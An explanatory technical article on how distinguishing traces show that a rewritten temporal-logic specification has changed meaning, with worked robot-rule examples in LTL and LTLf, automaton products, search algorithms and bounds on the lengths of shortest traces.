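# Distinguishing traces as human-readable evidence that a specification has changed

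## Specifications as sets of traces

A formal specification states how a system may behave, in a notation exact enough for a program to check behaviour against it. A simple example, in plain words, is that after an alarm a robot must stay stopped until a reset, and the reset must eventually happen. People rewrite specifications to simplify or repair them, and AI systems can now do the same. A rewrite that looks harmless can still change what the robot is allowed to do.

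For several widely used notations, an algorithm can decide whether the old and new versions of a specification agree on every possible behaviour. If they disagree, the algorithm can return a distinguishing trace, which is a concrete behaviour that exactly one version accepts. This is useful because a person can look at the behaviour instead of comparing two formulas in her head.

All of this depends on treating a specification as a set of behaviours. *Temporal logic, LTL* (Tripakis, 2019) describes a property as a set of infinite sequences, and every LTL formula as defining one such set. What the sequences contain is therefore important.

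### Propositions, letters and traces

The robot rule uses three propositions, each of which is true or false at any moment: alarm (the alarm is sounding), stop (the robot is standing still) and reset (someone is pressing reset). Time comes in steps, numbered from 0, and the truth values of all the propositions at one step make up a letter. A letter is usually written as the set of propositions that are true, so {alarm, stop} means that the alarm is sounding, the robot is standing still and nobody is pressing reset, while ∅ means that all three propositions are false.

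Three propositions give 2³ = 8 letters, and each further proposition doubles the count. Hausmann, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* that 20 propositions give about a million. Practical tools therefore handle many letters at once, using Boolean conditions such as "alarm and not reset".

A trace is a finite or infinite sequence of letters that records one behaviour. It contains only the facts that somebody chose to name. If nobody defined a proposition for the speed of the robot's arm, no trace will show the arm speeding up.

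Infinite traces may seem an odd choice for machines that people eventually switch off. But many systems have no planned end, and "the reset must come" is a claim that no finite record can refute, since the reset might always come one step later. The practical difficulty is that an infinite trace does not fit on a page. A lasso does: it is an infinite trace in the form of a finite stem followed by a finite cycle that repeats forever. In symbols it is uv^ω, where the stem u may be empty, the cycle v has at least one letter, and ω means "without end". Here is one for the robot:

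∅ ; cycle{ {alarm, stop} ; {stop} ; {reset} }

The trace starts with one quiet step, then repeats an alarm, a step of waiting and a reset forever. The "stem; cycle" layout is that of Spot, an open-source library for temporal logic and automata. The length of a lasso is the length of its stem plus that of its cycle, so this one has length 4.

That length depends on how the behaviour is written down. *Omega-Regular Robustness* (2025) notes that any such infinite word has many representations, and writing out the cycle above twice gives a lasso of length 7 for the same trace. For this reason, *Dual Adjunction Between Ω-Automata and Wilke Algebra Quotients* (2024) uses "lasso" only for the pair (u, v), not for the infinite word it represents.

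The language of a specification is the set of all traces that it accepts.

### The operators of linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is the notation of the running example. Temporal logic began in the 1950s as a tool for philosophical argument about time, and Amir Pnueli brought it to the study of programs in 1977, according to the short history that Geatti and Montanari (2025), in *Linear Temporal Logic*, give their students. An LTL formula combines propositions with the ordinary connectives (not, and, or, if–then) and with operators that refer to later steps. It is true or false at each position of a trace, and the trace satisfies it if it is true at position 0. For any formulas φ and ψ and any position i:

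- X φ ("next") is true at i if φ is true at i + 1.
- F φ ("eventually") is true at i if φ is true at some position j ≥ i.
- G φ ("always") is true at i if φ is true at every position j ≥ i.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at i if ψ is true at some position j ≥ i, and φ is true at every position k with i ≤ k < j.
- φ W ψ ("weak until") is true at i if φ U ψ is true at i, or if G φ is.

The English word "until" is vaguer than the operator. φ U ψ requires ψ to be true at some point, while φ W ψ also allows ψ never to be true, provided φ stays true forever. In both cases j may equal i, so if ψ is true immediately, φ doesn't have to be true at all.

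The robot rule and two rewrites of it look like this:

| Version | Formula |
|---|---|
| Old rule | G(alarm → (stop U reset)) |
| Rewrite A | G(alarm → (stop W reset)) |
| Rewrite B | G(alarm → X(stop U reset)) |

Rewrite A drops the requirement that the reset comes, so a robot that stands still forever with no reset now complies. Rewrite B moves the whole requirement one step later, so the robot may keep moving at the step when the alarm sounds. The English rule, "after an alarm the robot stays stopped", fits rewrite B about as well as it fits the old formula, because it leaves open whether the step of the alarm itself counts, which a formula has to specify.

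### The old rule on one trace

Take the lasso above and work from the inside of the old rule outwards.

| Position | Letter | stop U reset | alarm → (stop U reset) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∅ | false | true |
| 1 | {alarm, stop} | true | true |
| 2 | {stop} | true | true |
| 3 | {reset} | true | true |

At position 0, stop U reset is false because the robot is moving and there is no reset yet. But there is no alarm either, and an if–then statement with a false "if" part is true. At position 1 the alarm sounds, and stop U reset is true because stop is true at positions 1 and 2 and a reset comes at position 3. The same reset makes it true at position 2. At position 3 the reset alone makes it true, so it doesn't matter that the robot has begun to move again.

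Position 4 has the same letter as position 1, and the same letters follow both. LTL operators refer only to the present and the future, so a formula has the same truth value at both positions. The four rows therefore cover all of the infinitely many positions. The last column is true in every row, so the old rule accepts the trace. This method works for any LTL formula on any lasso, because a lasso of length n has at most n different continuations. Angluin, Fisman and Shoval (2022) state this bound as a proposition in *Polynomial Identification of ω-Automata*.

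### Traces that end

A plan usually reaches its goal and terminates, and Hausmann and colleagues give this as the reason planning researchers turned to finite traces. The resulting logic, LTLf, keeps the syntax of LTL but interprets it over finite traces. The usual reference is De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. Most of the operators carry over directly. F and U require their event to occur before the trace ends, and G covers only the positions that remain.

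The operator X needs a convention for finite traces because X φ is a claim about the letter at position i + 1, and there is no such letter at the last position. Under the usual convention, X φ is true only if a next position exists and φ is true there. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) calls this requirement a "subtle (but consequential)" departure from LTL. As a result, "next, p" and "next, not p" are both false at the last position, which can never happen on an infinite trace. This version of X is called strong next. Its companion, weak next, is short for ¬X¬φ. *LeanLTL* (2025) notes that at the end of a finite trace, strong next is false and weak next is true.

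People don't agree on how to write strong and weak next. In *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026), a plain X is the strong next. In Hausmann and colleagues, and in Spot, a plain X is the weak next and the strong one is X[!]. This difference has confused at least one expert. In the mailing-list exchange *Issue in translation from LTLf*, Marco Faella raised what looked to him like an error in Spot's translation of X p, and Alexandre Duret-Lutz, Spot's developer, replied that it depended on whether X was taken to be weak or strong. The choice matters for rewrite B because, on the one-step trace {alarm, stop}, the same written formula is false with a strong X and true with a weak one.

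### Automata

Formulas are convenient to write, but the algorithms that compare specifications mostly work on automata. A finite automaton has a finite number of states, one or more of them initial and some marked as accepting, and arrows between states that carry letters or conditions on letters. A run is a sequence of states that the automaton can pass through while reading a trace. One trace can have several runs, because a state may have several arrows for the same letter. The automaton accepts a finite trace if some run ends in an accepting state. An infinite trace has no end, so a Büchi automaton accepts it if some run visits accepting states infinitely often. Some tools mark arrows as accepting instead of states.

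The old rule needs only two states. Picture two circles side by side. The left one, "clear", is the initial state and has a double ring to mark it as accepting. The right one, "waiting", has a single ring. Four arrows connect them:

- from clear back to clear, if there is no alarm or there is a reset (six of the eight letters);
- from clear to waiting, if there is an alarm and a stop but no reset;
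- from waiting back to waiting, if there is a stop but no reset;
- from waiting to clear, if there is a reset.

The automaton has no transition for a robot that moves when it should be standing still. If a trace contains such a move, the run cannot continue, so the automaton rejects the trace.

On the example lasso, the run goes clear, clear, waiting, waiting, clear, waiting, waiting, clear, and so on. It returns to clear infinitely often, so the automaton accepts. If the alarm sounds once and the reset never comes, the run stays in waiting forever. It then visits clear only finitely often, so the automaton rejects. If "waiting" also had a double ring, the automaton would accept runs that wait forever, making it an automaton for rewrite A.

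The same picture also works for the LTLf reading of the old rule, because on a finite trace of at least one step, the run ends in clear exactly when no alarm is still open. Other formulas may need a separate automaton for each reading. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent finite automaton, and Spot can translate every LTL formula into a Büchi automaton, but the automaton may be much larger than the formula. For LTLf, Hausmann and colleagues give a worst-case size that is exponential in the length of the formula, or doubly exponential if every letter must lead to exactly one next state, and add that such blow-ups are rare in practice. Reward machines are closely related to these automata, but output a reward at each step instead of a single verdict.

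Büchi automata can also express more than LTL can. As Geatti and Montanari show their students, no LTL formula expresses the property that p is true at every even position, with no constraint on the odd ones. A Büchi automaton can express it with two states by alternating between them. Büchi automata accept exactly the ω-regular languages, and LTL formulas define only some of these.

### Equal languages and different texts

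Two specifications are equivalent if their languages are equal, meaning they give the same verdict on every trace. The definition doesn't refer to their text, which is a poor guide to equivalence because a large edit can leave the language unchanged and a small one can change it.

A classroom exercise in Duret-Lutz, in *Teaching LTL and ω-Automata with Spot*, asks students to simplify the formula

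(a R (a U b)) W b

where φ R ψ ("release") means that ψ stays true up to and including the first step at which φ is true, or forever if there is no such step. The answer is a U b. It takes only a few lines to see why. Suppose the long formula is true at some position. Either b is true there, and then a U b is true at once, or a R (a U b) is true there, and that already includes a U b. Conversely, suppose a U b is true. At every step before b arrives, both a and a U b are true, which is enough for a R (a U b), and then b arrives and satisfies the W. Nothing in the look of the two formulas gives this away. Duret-Lutz also had Spot generate random formulas until it had found ten that are equivalent to a U b, and the list includes b U (a U b), where the extra b does no work whatever.

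A small edit to a formula may or may not change its meaning. Moving an X may change nothing, as with FXp and XFp, which are listed as equivalent in Geatti and Montanari's slides. But they also warn that GF(enabled) → GF(taken), "if a move is available infinitely often then the system makes it infinitely often", is very different from GF(enabled → taken). On a trace where the move is available at every other step and the system never makes it, the first formula is false but the second is true, because enabled → taken is trivially true at each of the infinitely many steps when the move is unavailable. Replacing U by W in the robot rule changes only one character. So a reviewer who compares only the text may worry about a harmless rewrite and approve a serious one.

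### Why lassos are enough

A remaining worry is that two specifications might differ only on an infinite trace with no repeating pattern, such as one where alarms come at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Nobody could write that trace out in full as a list of letters, and a search through lassos would miss it.

If two ω-regular languages differ, they differ on some lasso, which Angluin and colleagues cite as a known result. When two ω-regular specifications differ, one of them accepts some trace that the other rejects. The set of all such traces is also ω-regular, so some Büchi automaton accepts exactly that set. An accepting run of this automaton visits accepting states infinitely often, and the automaton has only finitely many states, so the run visits some accepting state q infinitely often. For any two of those visits, the letters before the earlier visit form the stem of a lasso, and the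 letters between the two visits form its cycle. Reading the cycle takes the automaton from q back to q, so it can read the cycle forever and pass through q each time. The automaton therefore accepts this lasso, and the two specifications disagree on it.

The lasso can be long. Angluin and colleagues construct a Büchi automaton with 12 states that accepts every trace of the form "some number of a's, then b forever", except those where the number of a's is a positive multiple of 30. The shortest lasso that distinguishes its language from the set of all such traces therefore has length 31.

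## What a distinguishing trace proves

The difference set of two specifications is the set of all their distinguishing traces, that is, of all traces that exactly one of them accepts. If L(old) and L(new) are the languages of the two versions, the difference set has two parts:

- the old-only traces, which are in L(old) but not in L(new), so the change forbids them;
- the new-only traces, which are in L(new) but not in L(old), so the change allows them.

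Either part may be empty, which gives four possible relations between the versions. They need different kinds of evidence.

| Old-only traces | New-only traces | Relation | What proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | equivalent | an argument that covers all traces |
| some | none | strengthening | one old-only trace, and an argument that no new-only trace exists |
| none | some | weakening | one new-only trace, and an argument that no old-only trace exists |
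| some | some | incomparable | one trace in each direction |

Incomparable is the only relation that traces can prove on their own.

### Diff witnesses

This way of comparing versions comes from model-driven engineering, where engineers describe software in diagrams and keep revising them. Maoz, Ringert and Rumpe, in *A Manifesto for Semantic Model Differencing*, a workshop paper from October 2010, objected that existing tools compared only the elements and structure of the diagrams. They proposed an operator whose output is a set of "diff witnesses", meaning instances of one model that are not instances of the other:

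diff(e₁, e₂) = { s | s ∈ sem(e₁) and s ∉ sem(e₂) }

Here sem(e) is the set of everything model e allows. The order of the arguments matters because diff(old, new) contains the witnesses that only the old model allows, while diff(new, old) contains those that only the new model allows.

Maoz and colleagues give the example of a diagram of a company. A design review found that the diagram wrongly let an employee have more than two tasks and did not count managers as employees, and the engineers corrected both mistakes. One witness, allowed only by the old version, is a company where an employee has too many tasks, which the new version rightly forbids. Another, allowed only by the new version, is a company where a manager manages himself. Maoz and colleagues suggest asking the domain expert whether this should be allowed, a question that would not have come up from a list of edits to the diagram.

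Their prototype also had a COMPARE command that returned one of the four relations. For class diagrams, it searched only up to a user-chosen number of objects, so "equivalent" meant that no witness existed within that limit. The research group's project page, *Semantic Differencing Operators for Model Comparisons*, by Kautz, Maoz and colleagues, lists later operators for several kinds of diagram. *Dynamic Symbolic Execution for Semantic Difference Analysis of Component and Connector Architectures* (2025) still uses the idea, computing diff witnesses as pairs of an input and an output.

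### The two rewrites, checked by hand

The old robot rule is G(alarm → (stop U reset)). Rewrite A replaces U by W, and rewrite B puts an X before the bracket. Here are their verdicts on four lassos:

| Trace | Old rule | Rewrite A | Rewrite B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cycle{ {alarm, stop} } | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| {alarm, reset} ; cycle{ ∅ } | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| {alarm} ; cycle{ {reset} } | rejects | rejects | accepts |
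| ∅ ; cycle{ {alarm, stop} ; {stop} ; {reset} } | accepts | accepts | accepts |

In the first trace, the alarm sounds forever, the robot stands still forever and nobody presses reset. Rewrite A no longer requires the reset, so this is a new-only trace for it.

Rewrite A is a weakening of the old rule, so it has no old-only trace. By definition, stop W reset is true wherever stop U reset is true, so a trace that satisfies the old rule at every alarm also satisfies rewrite A at every alarm. It also follows from the definition that in every new-only trace, from some alarm onwards, the robot stands still forever and no reset comes.

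The second trace is old-only for rewrite B. The alarm and the reset come in the same step, and nothing happens after that. That reset satisfies the old rule, but under rewrite B only a reset at step 1 or later counts, and the trace has none.

The third trace is new-only for rewrite B. The robot is moving when the alarm sounds, and the reset comes one step later. The old rule rejects this because the robot had to be standing still at step 0. Rewrite B starts its requirement at step 1, where the reset is already there. (The table has the robot moving throughout the cycle, but the verdicts would be the same if it stood still.)

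So rewrite B is incomparable with the old rule. Someone who saw only the new-only trace would probably think rewrite B was a small relaxation that gives the robot one step to react. But under rewrite B, a person who pressed reset at the moment of the alarm must also press it again.

### What one trace leaves open

A distinguishing trace proves that two versions differ on a specific behaviour and shows which version allows it. Further testing cannot overturn this. Agreement on a trace, however, does not prove that versions are equivalent. All three versions accept the fourth trace in the table, but no two of them are equivalent.

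We can't tell from a single trace how much a specification has changed. Suppose someone deletes the robot rule altogether, so that every trace is acceptable. Then cycle{ {alarm, stop} } is a new-only trace of that change, just as it is of rewrite A, although deleting the rule allows far more than rewrite A does.

Measuring the size of a change takes a separate calculation. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief et al., 2026) uses several language models to translate the same English requirement into LTLf, then builds automata for the traces on which the candidate formulas disagree, in both directions. It measures how far apart two candidates are by their Jaccard distance, which is, among the traces that at least one formula accepts, the share that the other rejects. The sets of traces are usually infinite, so it counts only traces from a search of limited depth, and a different limit could give a different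 number. The mean distance between candidates was 0.043 for a set of requirements that averaged 9 words and 0.472 for Virginia's driving laws, which averaged 273 words.

A single trace also can't show that no trace distinguishes the specifications in the other direction, as rewrite B illustrates, or whether anybody wanted the change. The engineers in the company example wanted the change shown by one of their two witnesses and had apparently not thought of the other.

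### Why equivalence has no matching certificate

A trace that satisfies one specification and violates the other proves that the two differ. No single trace can prove that they are equivalent, because equivalence is a claim about every trace. The argument that rewrite A has no old-only traces was short, but it relied on a fact about U and W, so another pair of formulas would need a different argument.

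Equivalent formulas probably do not always have short proofs of equivalence. Sistla and Clarke showed in 1985 that deciding whether any trace satisfies an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete, a result Kuhtz and Finkbeiner cite in *Weak Kripke Structures and LTL*. A formula is equivalent to "false" exactly when no trace satisfies it, so deciding equivalence is at least as hard. If every true equivalence had a short certificate that a program could check quickly, the complexity classes NP and PSPACE would be equal, which most computer scientists believe is false.

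By the same reasoning, distinguishing traces can't all be short either. For some pairs of formulas, the shortest one is exponentially longer than the formulas. But a distinguishing trace is always the same simple kind of object, and in many practical cases, like the robot rule, it fits on one line.

Certificates for positive results exist, but they need more tooling. Heath and Miller (2015), in *A framework for proof certificates in finite state exploration*, have a model checker write out its evidence as a formal document, which a trusted proof checker examines. Their examples include certificates for bisimulation, a strict form of equivalence that matches two systems state by state. *Certifying Phase Abstraction* (2024) presents a certificate format for hardware model checking, also with an independent checker. These methods let people trust a small checker instead of a large tool, but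 people still can't confirm that two specifications agree by reading the certificate, the way they can confirm a difference by reading a distinguishing trace.

### Checking a trace without trusting the tool

A tool that searches for distinguishing traces may be large and contain bugs. This doesn't matter much once it has returned a trace, because anyone can check the trace by evaluating both formulas on it. If the verdicts differ, the specifications differ.

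The evaluation is cheap. It needs only a table like the earlier one for the old rule, with a truth value for each subformula at each position. On finite traces, the time to fill it in grows only polynomially with the size of the formula and the trace, as Bundala and Ouaknine explain in *On the Complexity of Temporal-Logic Path Checking* (2013). The old robot rule has six subformulas, counting the three propositions and the rule itself, so a trace of length 2 needs a table of twelve entries. Kuhtz and Finkbeiner (2012), in *Efficient Parallel Path Checking for Linear-Time Temporal Logic With Past and Bounds*, point out that if one works backwards from the end, each subformula takes only constant time per step. This works because of the expansion law for U:

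φ U ψ ≡ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U ψ))

φ U ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ U ψ is true at the next step. The same law holds with W in place of U.

A lasso has no last position from which to start evaluating a formula backwards. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* takes the value after the last position of the cycle from the cycle's first position, so a value in the cycle may depend on itself. One way to resolve this is to assume a value for the step after the cycle, work backwards through the cycle twice, starting the second pass from the result of the first, and then continue into the stem. The initial assumption is "false" for U and "true" for W.

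The trace cycle{ {alarm, stop} } shows why the assumption matters. It has one position, where reset is false and stop is true. The expansion law therefore requires only that the value at that position equal itself, which both "true" and "false" satisfy. The only difference between the old rule and rewrite A is that U takes "false", because the reset never comes, and W takes "true", because waiting forever is allowed.

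Theoretical results also show that lassos are easy to check. Kuhtz and Finkbeiner prove that checking an LTL formula on a lasso belongs to a class of problems that can be solved very fast in parallel. In *Model Checking a Path (Preliminary Report)*, Markey and Schnoebelen (2003) studied several extended temporal logics and found that checking a single finite or lasso-shaped run is usually efficient there too.

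For the check to mean anything, the formulas must be the ones people actually use, and the checker and the tool must give the operator X the same meaning on finite traces.

### Three answers that could not all be true

Anton Pirogov's 2018 message to the Spot mailing list, *A bug in determinization procedure of Spot?*, shows how useful this kind of check can be. It describes three automata that should have had the same language: a Büchi automaton A, a deterministic automaton B that his own tool had produced from A, and a deterministic automaton C that Spot had produced from A. Spot's equivalence test reported that A was equivalent to both B and C, but that B and C were not equivalent to each other, so at least one of these answers had to be wrong.

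Pirogov then searched for a distinguishing trace for each pair of automata in each direction. Five of the six searches found nothing. The sixth found a trace that C accepted and B rejected, cycle{!p; p}, in which p alternates between false and true forever. He ran all three automata on it, and only C accepted it, so Spot's automaton was the wrong one.

A has only two states, so readers can easily confirm that it rejects the trace. A must read a step where p is true to reach its accepting state, and another such step to leave it. It therefore accepts exactly the traces in which p is true at two consecutive steps infinitely often. In cycle{!p; p}, p is never true at two consecutive steps.

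Duret-Lutz, Spot's developer, traced the error to a label in the file for A that described its language as "stutter-invariant", meaning that repeating a letter never changes whether a word is accepted. The label was false, because A rejects the lasso cycle{!p; p} but accepts cycle{!p; p; p}. It had switched on an optimization that is correct only for stutter-invariant languages. When Duret-Lutz told Spot to ignore the label, Spot produced a correct automaton. But Spot's own test for stutter-invariance also wrongly classified A as stutter-invariant. Spot had eight implementations of this test, and only the default one gave the wrong answer.

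On 25 March, Duret-Lutz (2018) released Spot 2.5.2, which fixed a faulty optimization in the default test. The release notes don't mention Pirogov's report, but they describe a matching fault.

The false answer was the positive one, that A and C were equivalent. Pirogov suspected that the equivalence test had used the same faulty procedure on A, and so had in effect compared the wrong automaton with itself. He could not have detected this from the answer "equivalent" alone. The negative answer came from the same software, but he could check it because it came with a trace.

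### Using the direction of a change to save work

Knowing the direction of a change is also useful to programs. *Evolution-Aware Heuristics for GR(1) Realizability Checking* (Ma'ayan, Maoz and Ringert, ASE 2025) uses it to speed up realizability checks, which determine whether some controller can keep a specification's guarantees in every environment that keeps its assumptions. These checks are comparatively fast for GR(1), a fragment of LTL, but they can still take minutes, and developers rerun them after almost every edit.

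Their method first computes a "local semantic diff" between the previous and current versions. It compares the initial conditions, the step-by-step rules and the conditions that must hold infinitely often, separately for assumptions and guarantees. It records whether the edit strengthened each of these, weakened it, did both or did neither. An initial condition counts as strengthened if some state satisfies the old condition but not the new one, which is the old-only test applied to single states.

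Because the method compares the parts separately, it may report a change when the specification as a whole has the same meaning. For example, a new condition might already follow from two old ones together. A report of no change, however, is always correct. A distinguishing trace proves that the meaning has changed, but failing to find one in a partial search does not prove that the meaning is unchanged.

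The program can then use the directions to save computation. If the old version was unrealizable and the edit only strengthened guarantees or weakened assumptions, the new version is unrealizable too, so the program can skip the expensive computation. In other cases, it can restart that computation from stored results.

Ma'ayan and colleagues tested this on 3,100 pairs of successive versions, recorded while 11 teams of computer science undergraduates wrote specifications for robots. A shortcut applied to nearly 70% of the pairs, and in about 24% it gave the answer without the expensive computation. The mean time for a check fell from 34.6 to 23.4 seconds, but the median fell only from 4.03 to 3.55 seconds, so most of the benefit was in the slow checks. When a shortcut applied to a check that had taken over a minute, the average speed-up was about eightfold. But the shortcut that applied most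 often, to 24% of pairs, saved only about 11% of the time on such slow checks, which was not statistically significant.

The local diff produces yes/no flags for the program to use, but no example behaviour for the developer to look at. Ma'ayan and colleagues leave its use in reviewing specifications to future work.

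## Computing a distinguishing trace

The traces for rewrites A and B came from thinking about what U, W and X mean. A program can find such traces by running both versions side by side on the same letters and searching for a behaviour on which their verdicts differ. The search is simplest for finite traces, where the verdict depends only on the state in which an automaton ends.

### Finite traces

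Consider two LTLf rules that ignore whether the robot moves. The "same-or-later" rule says that every alarm needs a reset at the same step or later, and the "strictly-later" rule says that the reset must come at a later step:

G(alarm → F reset)

G(alarm → X[!] F reset)

Here X[!] is the strong next, which requires a next step to exist. Each rule has an automaton with two states: "clear", which is initial and accepting, and "open", which means that some alarm still needs a reset. The two automata differ only in when they change state:

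| Change of state | Same-or-later | Strictly-later |
|---|---|---|
| clear to open | an alarm without a reset | any alarm |
| open to clear | any reset | a reset without an alarm |

On every other letter, the automaton stays in its current state. Both automata are deterministic and complete, meaning every state has exactly one outgoing arrow for each letter.

The product of two automata is a larger automaton whose states are pairs, with one state from each. Reading a letter moves both members of the pair at once. Here the product starts in (clear, clear), where the first member belongs to the same-or-later rule. These are all the pairs it can reach:

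| Pair | ∅ | {alarm} | {reset} | {alarm, reset} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear, clear | clear, clear | open, open | clear, clear | clear, open |
| open, open | open, open | open, open | clear, clear | clear, open |
| clear, open | clear, open | open, open | clear, clear | clear, open |

If a trace ends in (clear, open), the same-or-later rule accepts it and the strictly-later rule rejects it. So the task is to find a path from the start to a pair with exactly one accepting member. Breadth-first search does this in order of distance:

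1. Put the starting pair in a queue.
2. Take the pair at the front of the queue and work out where each letter leads.
3. For each new pair, record the pair and the letter that led to it. If exactly one of its members is accepting, stop. Otherwise, add it to the back of the queue.
4. If the queue runs empty, the two specifications are equivalent.

Following the records back to the start gives the trace. The search visits pairs in order of their distance from the start, so the first distinguishing trace it finds is a shortest one. In this example, it is the one-step trace {alarm, reset}. The same-or-later rule accepts this trace because the reset comes in the same step as the alarm, but the strictly-later rule rejects it because there is no later step.

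The table also shows that the strictly-later rule accepts no trace that the same-or-later rule rejects. Such a trace would have to end in (open, clear), and the product never reaches that pair. Because the search is complete, this proves that replacing the same-or-later rule with the strictly-later one strengthens the specification.

### The length of the shortest trace

Suppose the automata have m and n states. Their product has at most mn pairs, and a shortest path never visits a pair twice, so it has at most mn − 1 letters. For complete deterministic automata, Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues (2011) give a better bound of m + n − 2 in *Remarks on Separating Words* and note that it is the best possible. For two automata with ten states each, this is 18 letters instead of 99.

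The argument for this bound comes from the standard method for minimizing automata. Put the two automata side by side and treat them as one automaton with m + n states. Call two states k-equivalent if no word of at most k letters leads one of them to acceptance and the other to rejection. For k = 0, this sorts the states into two groups, accepting and rejecting. (If all the states were of one kind, the two languages would be equal.)

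Raising k by one can only split groups. Two states stay together if they have the same verdict and every letter leads them to states that were together in the previous round. So if a round splits nothing, the next round starts from the same groups and also splits nothing. Every round before that adds at least one group. There are two groups at the start and at most m + n at the end, so at most m + n − 2 rounds split anything. If the languages differ, the two initial states end up in different groups, so some word of at most m + n − 2 letters separates them. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) proves the bound this way.

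For the alarm rules, the bound is 2 and the shortest trace has length 1. *Minimal DFAs Witnessing Language Inequivalence* (Martens, 2026) gives an example that reaches the bound. Its two automata have four and five states and use the single letter a, and the shortest word that distinguishes them is seven a's.

Working with pairs or groups also makes the search practical. The alternative is to try every word up to a length equal to the square of the number of states, which *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) calls "a terrible algorithm". For the alarm rules, with four states in total and four letters, that would mean trying more than four billion words.

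The bound applies only to complete automata, so the robot automaton from the first section, which has no arrow for a forbidden move, needs a third state for "already violated". Demaine and colleagues note that the bound for nondeterministic automata is exponential in m and n. Reward machines need a separate bound because they output numbers instead of verdicts.

The bound also covers only the shortest trace overall, whichever direction that is. The shortest old-only trace may be much longer. *Length of the Shortest Word in the Intersection of Regular Languages* (2009) constructs, for any m and n, two deterministic automata with m and n states whose shortest common word has mn − 1 letters. Swapping accepting and rejecting states in the second automaton turns "both accept" into "only the first accepts", so the shortest trace in a chosen direction can also have mn − 1 letters. When a change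 is incomparable, a reviewer needs one trace in each direction, and one may be far longer than the other.

When even the shortest distinguishing word is long, an automaton may be a smaller witness. Martens proposes using one whose language is contained in one of the two languages but not in the other. For his example with seven a's, a two-state automaton is enough, and it shows that one version accepts every odd number of a's while the other does not. Finding a shortest distinguishing word takes polynomial time, but deciding whether a witness automaton of a given size exists is NP-complete.

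### Infinite traces

An infinite trace has no last state, so marking pairs is not enough. The search has to look for a cycle instead. To find new-only traces of two LTL formulas, a program does the following:

1. Negate the old formula.
2. Translate the new formula and the negated old formula into Büchi automata.
3. Build their product, which accepts the traces that satisfy the new formula and violate the old one.
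4. Run an emptiness check, which looks for a cycle that the product can reach and that contains an accepting state of each automaton.
5. If there is one, read off a lasso, with the path to the cycle as its stem.

Running the same steps with the roles exchanged gives an old-only trace, or a proof that there is none.

The accepting states in step 4 can occur in different pairs on the cycle, because each automaton only has to visit its own accepting states infinitely often.

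One way to run the emptiness check is to divide the product into strongly connected components, which are maximal groups of states that can all reach one another. Every cycle lies inside one component, and if a component contains a cycle, a path can loop through any of its states we choose. So the product accepts some trace exactly when some reachable component contains a cycle and an accepting state of each automaton. Finding all the components takes time linear in the size of the product. A 2026 teaching notebook from Spot includes a version that prints each component as it goes and skips those without a cycle.

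Duret-Lutz gives one direction of the procedure as a short Python function in his teaching paper. His example compares G(p → Fq), "every p is followed by a q", with Gp → Fq, "if p is always true, then q happens at some point". The function finds this lasso, which only the second formula accepts:

¬p ∨ q ; p ∧ ¬q ; cycle{ ¬q }

The first formula is false because p is true at the second step and q never follows. The second formula is true because p is false or q is true at the first step. Each step is a condition instead of a single letter. Three letters satisfy the first condition, one satisfies the second and two satisfy the third, so this line represents at least six lassos.

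### Rewrite A, state by state

For the robot, the old rule is G(alarm → (stop U reset)), and rewrite A has W in place of U. A new-only trace must satisfy rewrite A and the negation of the old rule, which is

F(alarm ∧ ¬(stop U reset))

In words, there is an alarm after which either no reset ever comes, or the robot moves before one does.

The automaton for rewrite A is the one from the first section, with the states clear and waiting, both accepting. The automaton for the negated old rule needs three states:

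- "watching" is the initial state and is not accepting. The automaton can stay there on any letter.
- "unmet" is accepting. The automaton can go there from watching when there is an alarm and a stop but no reset, and it can stay there as long as there is a stop and no reset.
- "broken" is accepting, and the automaton stays there forever. It gets there from watching on an alarm with neither stop nor reset, or from unmet on any letter with neither.

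This automaton is nondeterministic. At an alarm with a stop and no reset, it can either move to unmet or keep scanning for a later alarm. It accepts a trace if at least one such alarm goes unanswered.

The product has 2 × 3 = 6 pairs, but it can reach only three of them:

| Pair | Condition on the letter | Next pair |
|---|---|---|
| clear, watching | no alarm, or a reset | clear, watching |
| clear, watching | alarm and stop, no reset | waiting, watching **or** waiting, unmet |
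| waiting, watching | reset | clear, watching |
| waiting, watching | stop, no reset | waiting, watching |
| waiting, watching | alarm and stop, no reset | waiting, unmet |
| waiting, unmet | stop, no reset | waiting, unmet |

The product never reaches the broken state, because the robot would have to move when it should be standing still, and rewrite A's automaton has no transition for that.

There are two components. The first consists of (clear, watching) and (waiting, watching). It has cycles, but the negated old rule's automaton has no accepting state there. The second consists of (waiting, unmet) alone, which has an arrow to itself and in which both members are accepting. So the emptiness check succeeds. One letter leads from the start to this pair, and one letter repeats there:

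alarm ∧ stop ∧ ¬reset ; cycle{ stop ∧ ¬reset }

In this trace, the alarm sounds once, the robot stands still forever and nobody presses reset. If we let the alarm sound at every step, which the conditions allow, we get the trace cycle{ {alarm, stop} } from the previous section. That trace has a lasso of length 1, while the product gave one of length 2. Taking the first lasso found therefore does not guarantee a shortest one.

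To check for an old-only trace, we exchange the roles and combine the old rule with the negation of rewrite A. The arrows stay the same, but the accepting states change. Waiting is no longer accepting because the old rule does not allow waiting forever, and unmet is no longer accepting because rewrite A does allow it. The negated rewrite now accepts only in broken. The product still reaches the same three pairs, none of which contains broken, so it accepts nothing and there is no old-only trace. Rewrite A is therefore a weakening, as the argument by hand also showed.

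### Negating a formula and complementing an automaton

The procedure negates a formula before translating it. Negation takes little computation because it adds only one symbol. If the translator requires the negation to be next to the propositions, it can push it inwards by swapping each operator for its dual, for example F for G, which keeps the formula about the same length. Translation may take a lot of computation, but the worst case is the same for the negated formula as for the original.

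If a specification exists only as an automaton, there is no formula to negate, so the program has to build the automaton's complement, which accepts exactly the traces that the original rejects. For a complete deterministic automaton on finite traces, the program can do this by swapping the accepting and rejecting states.

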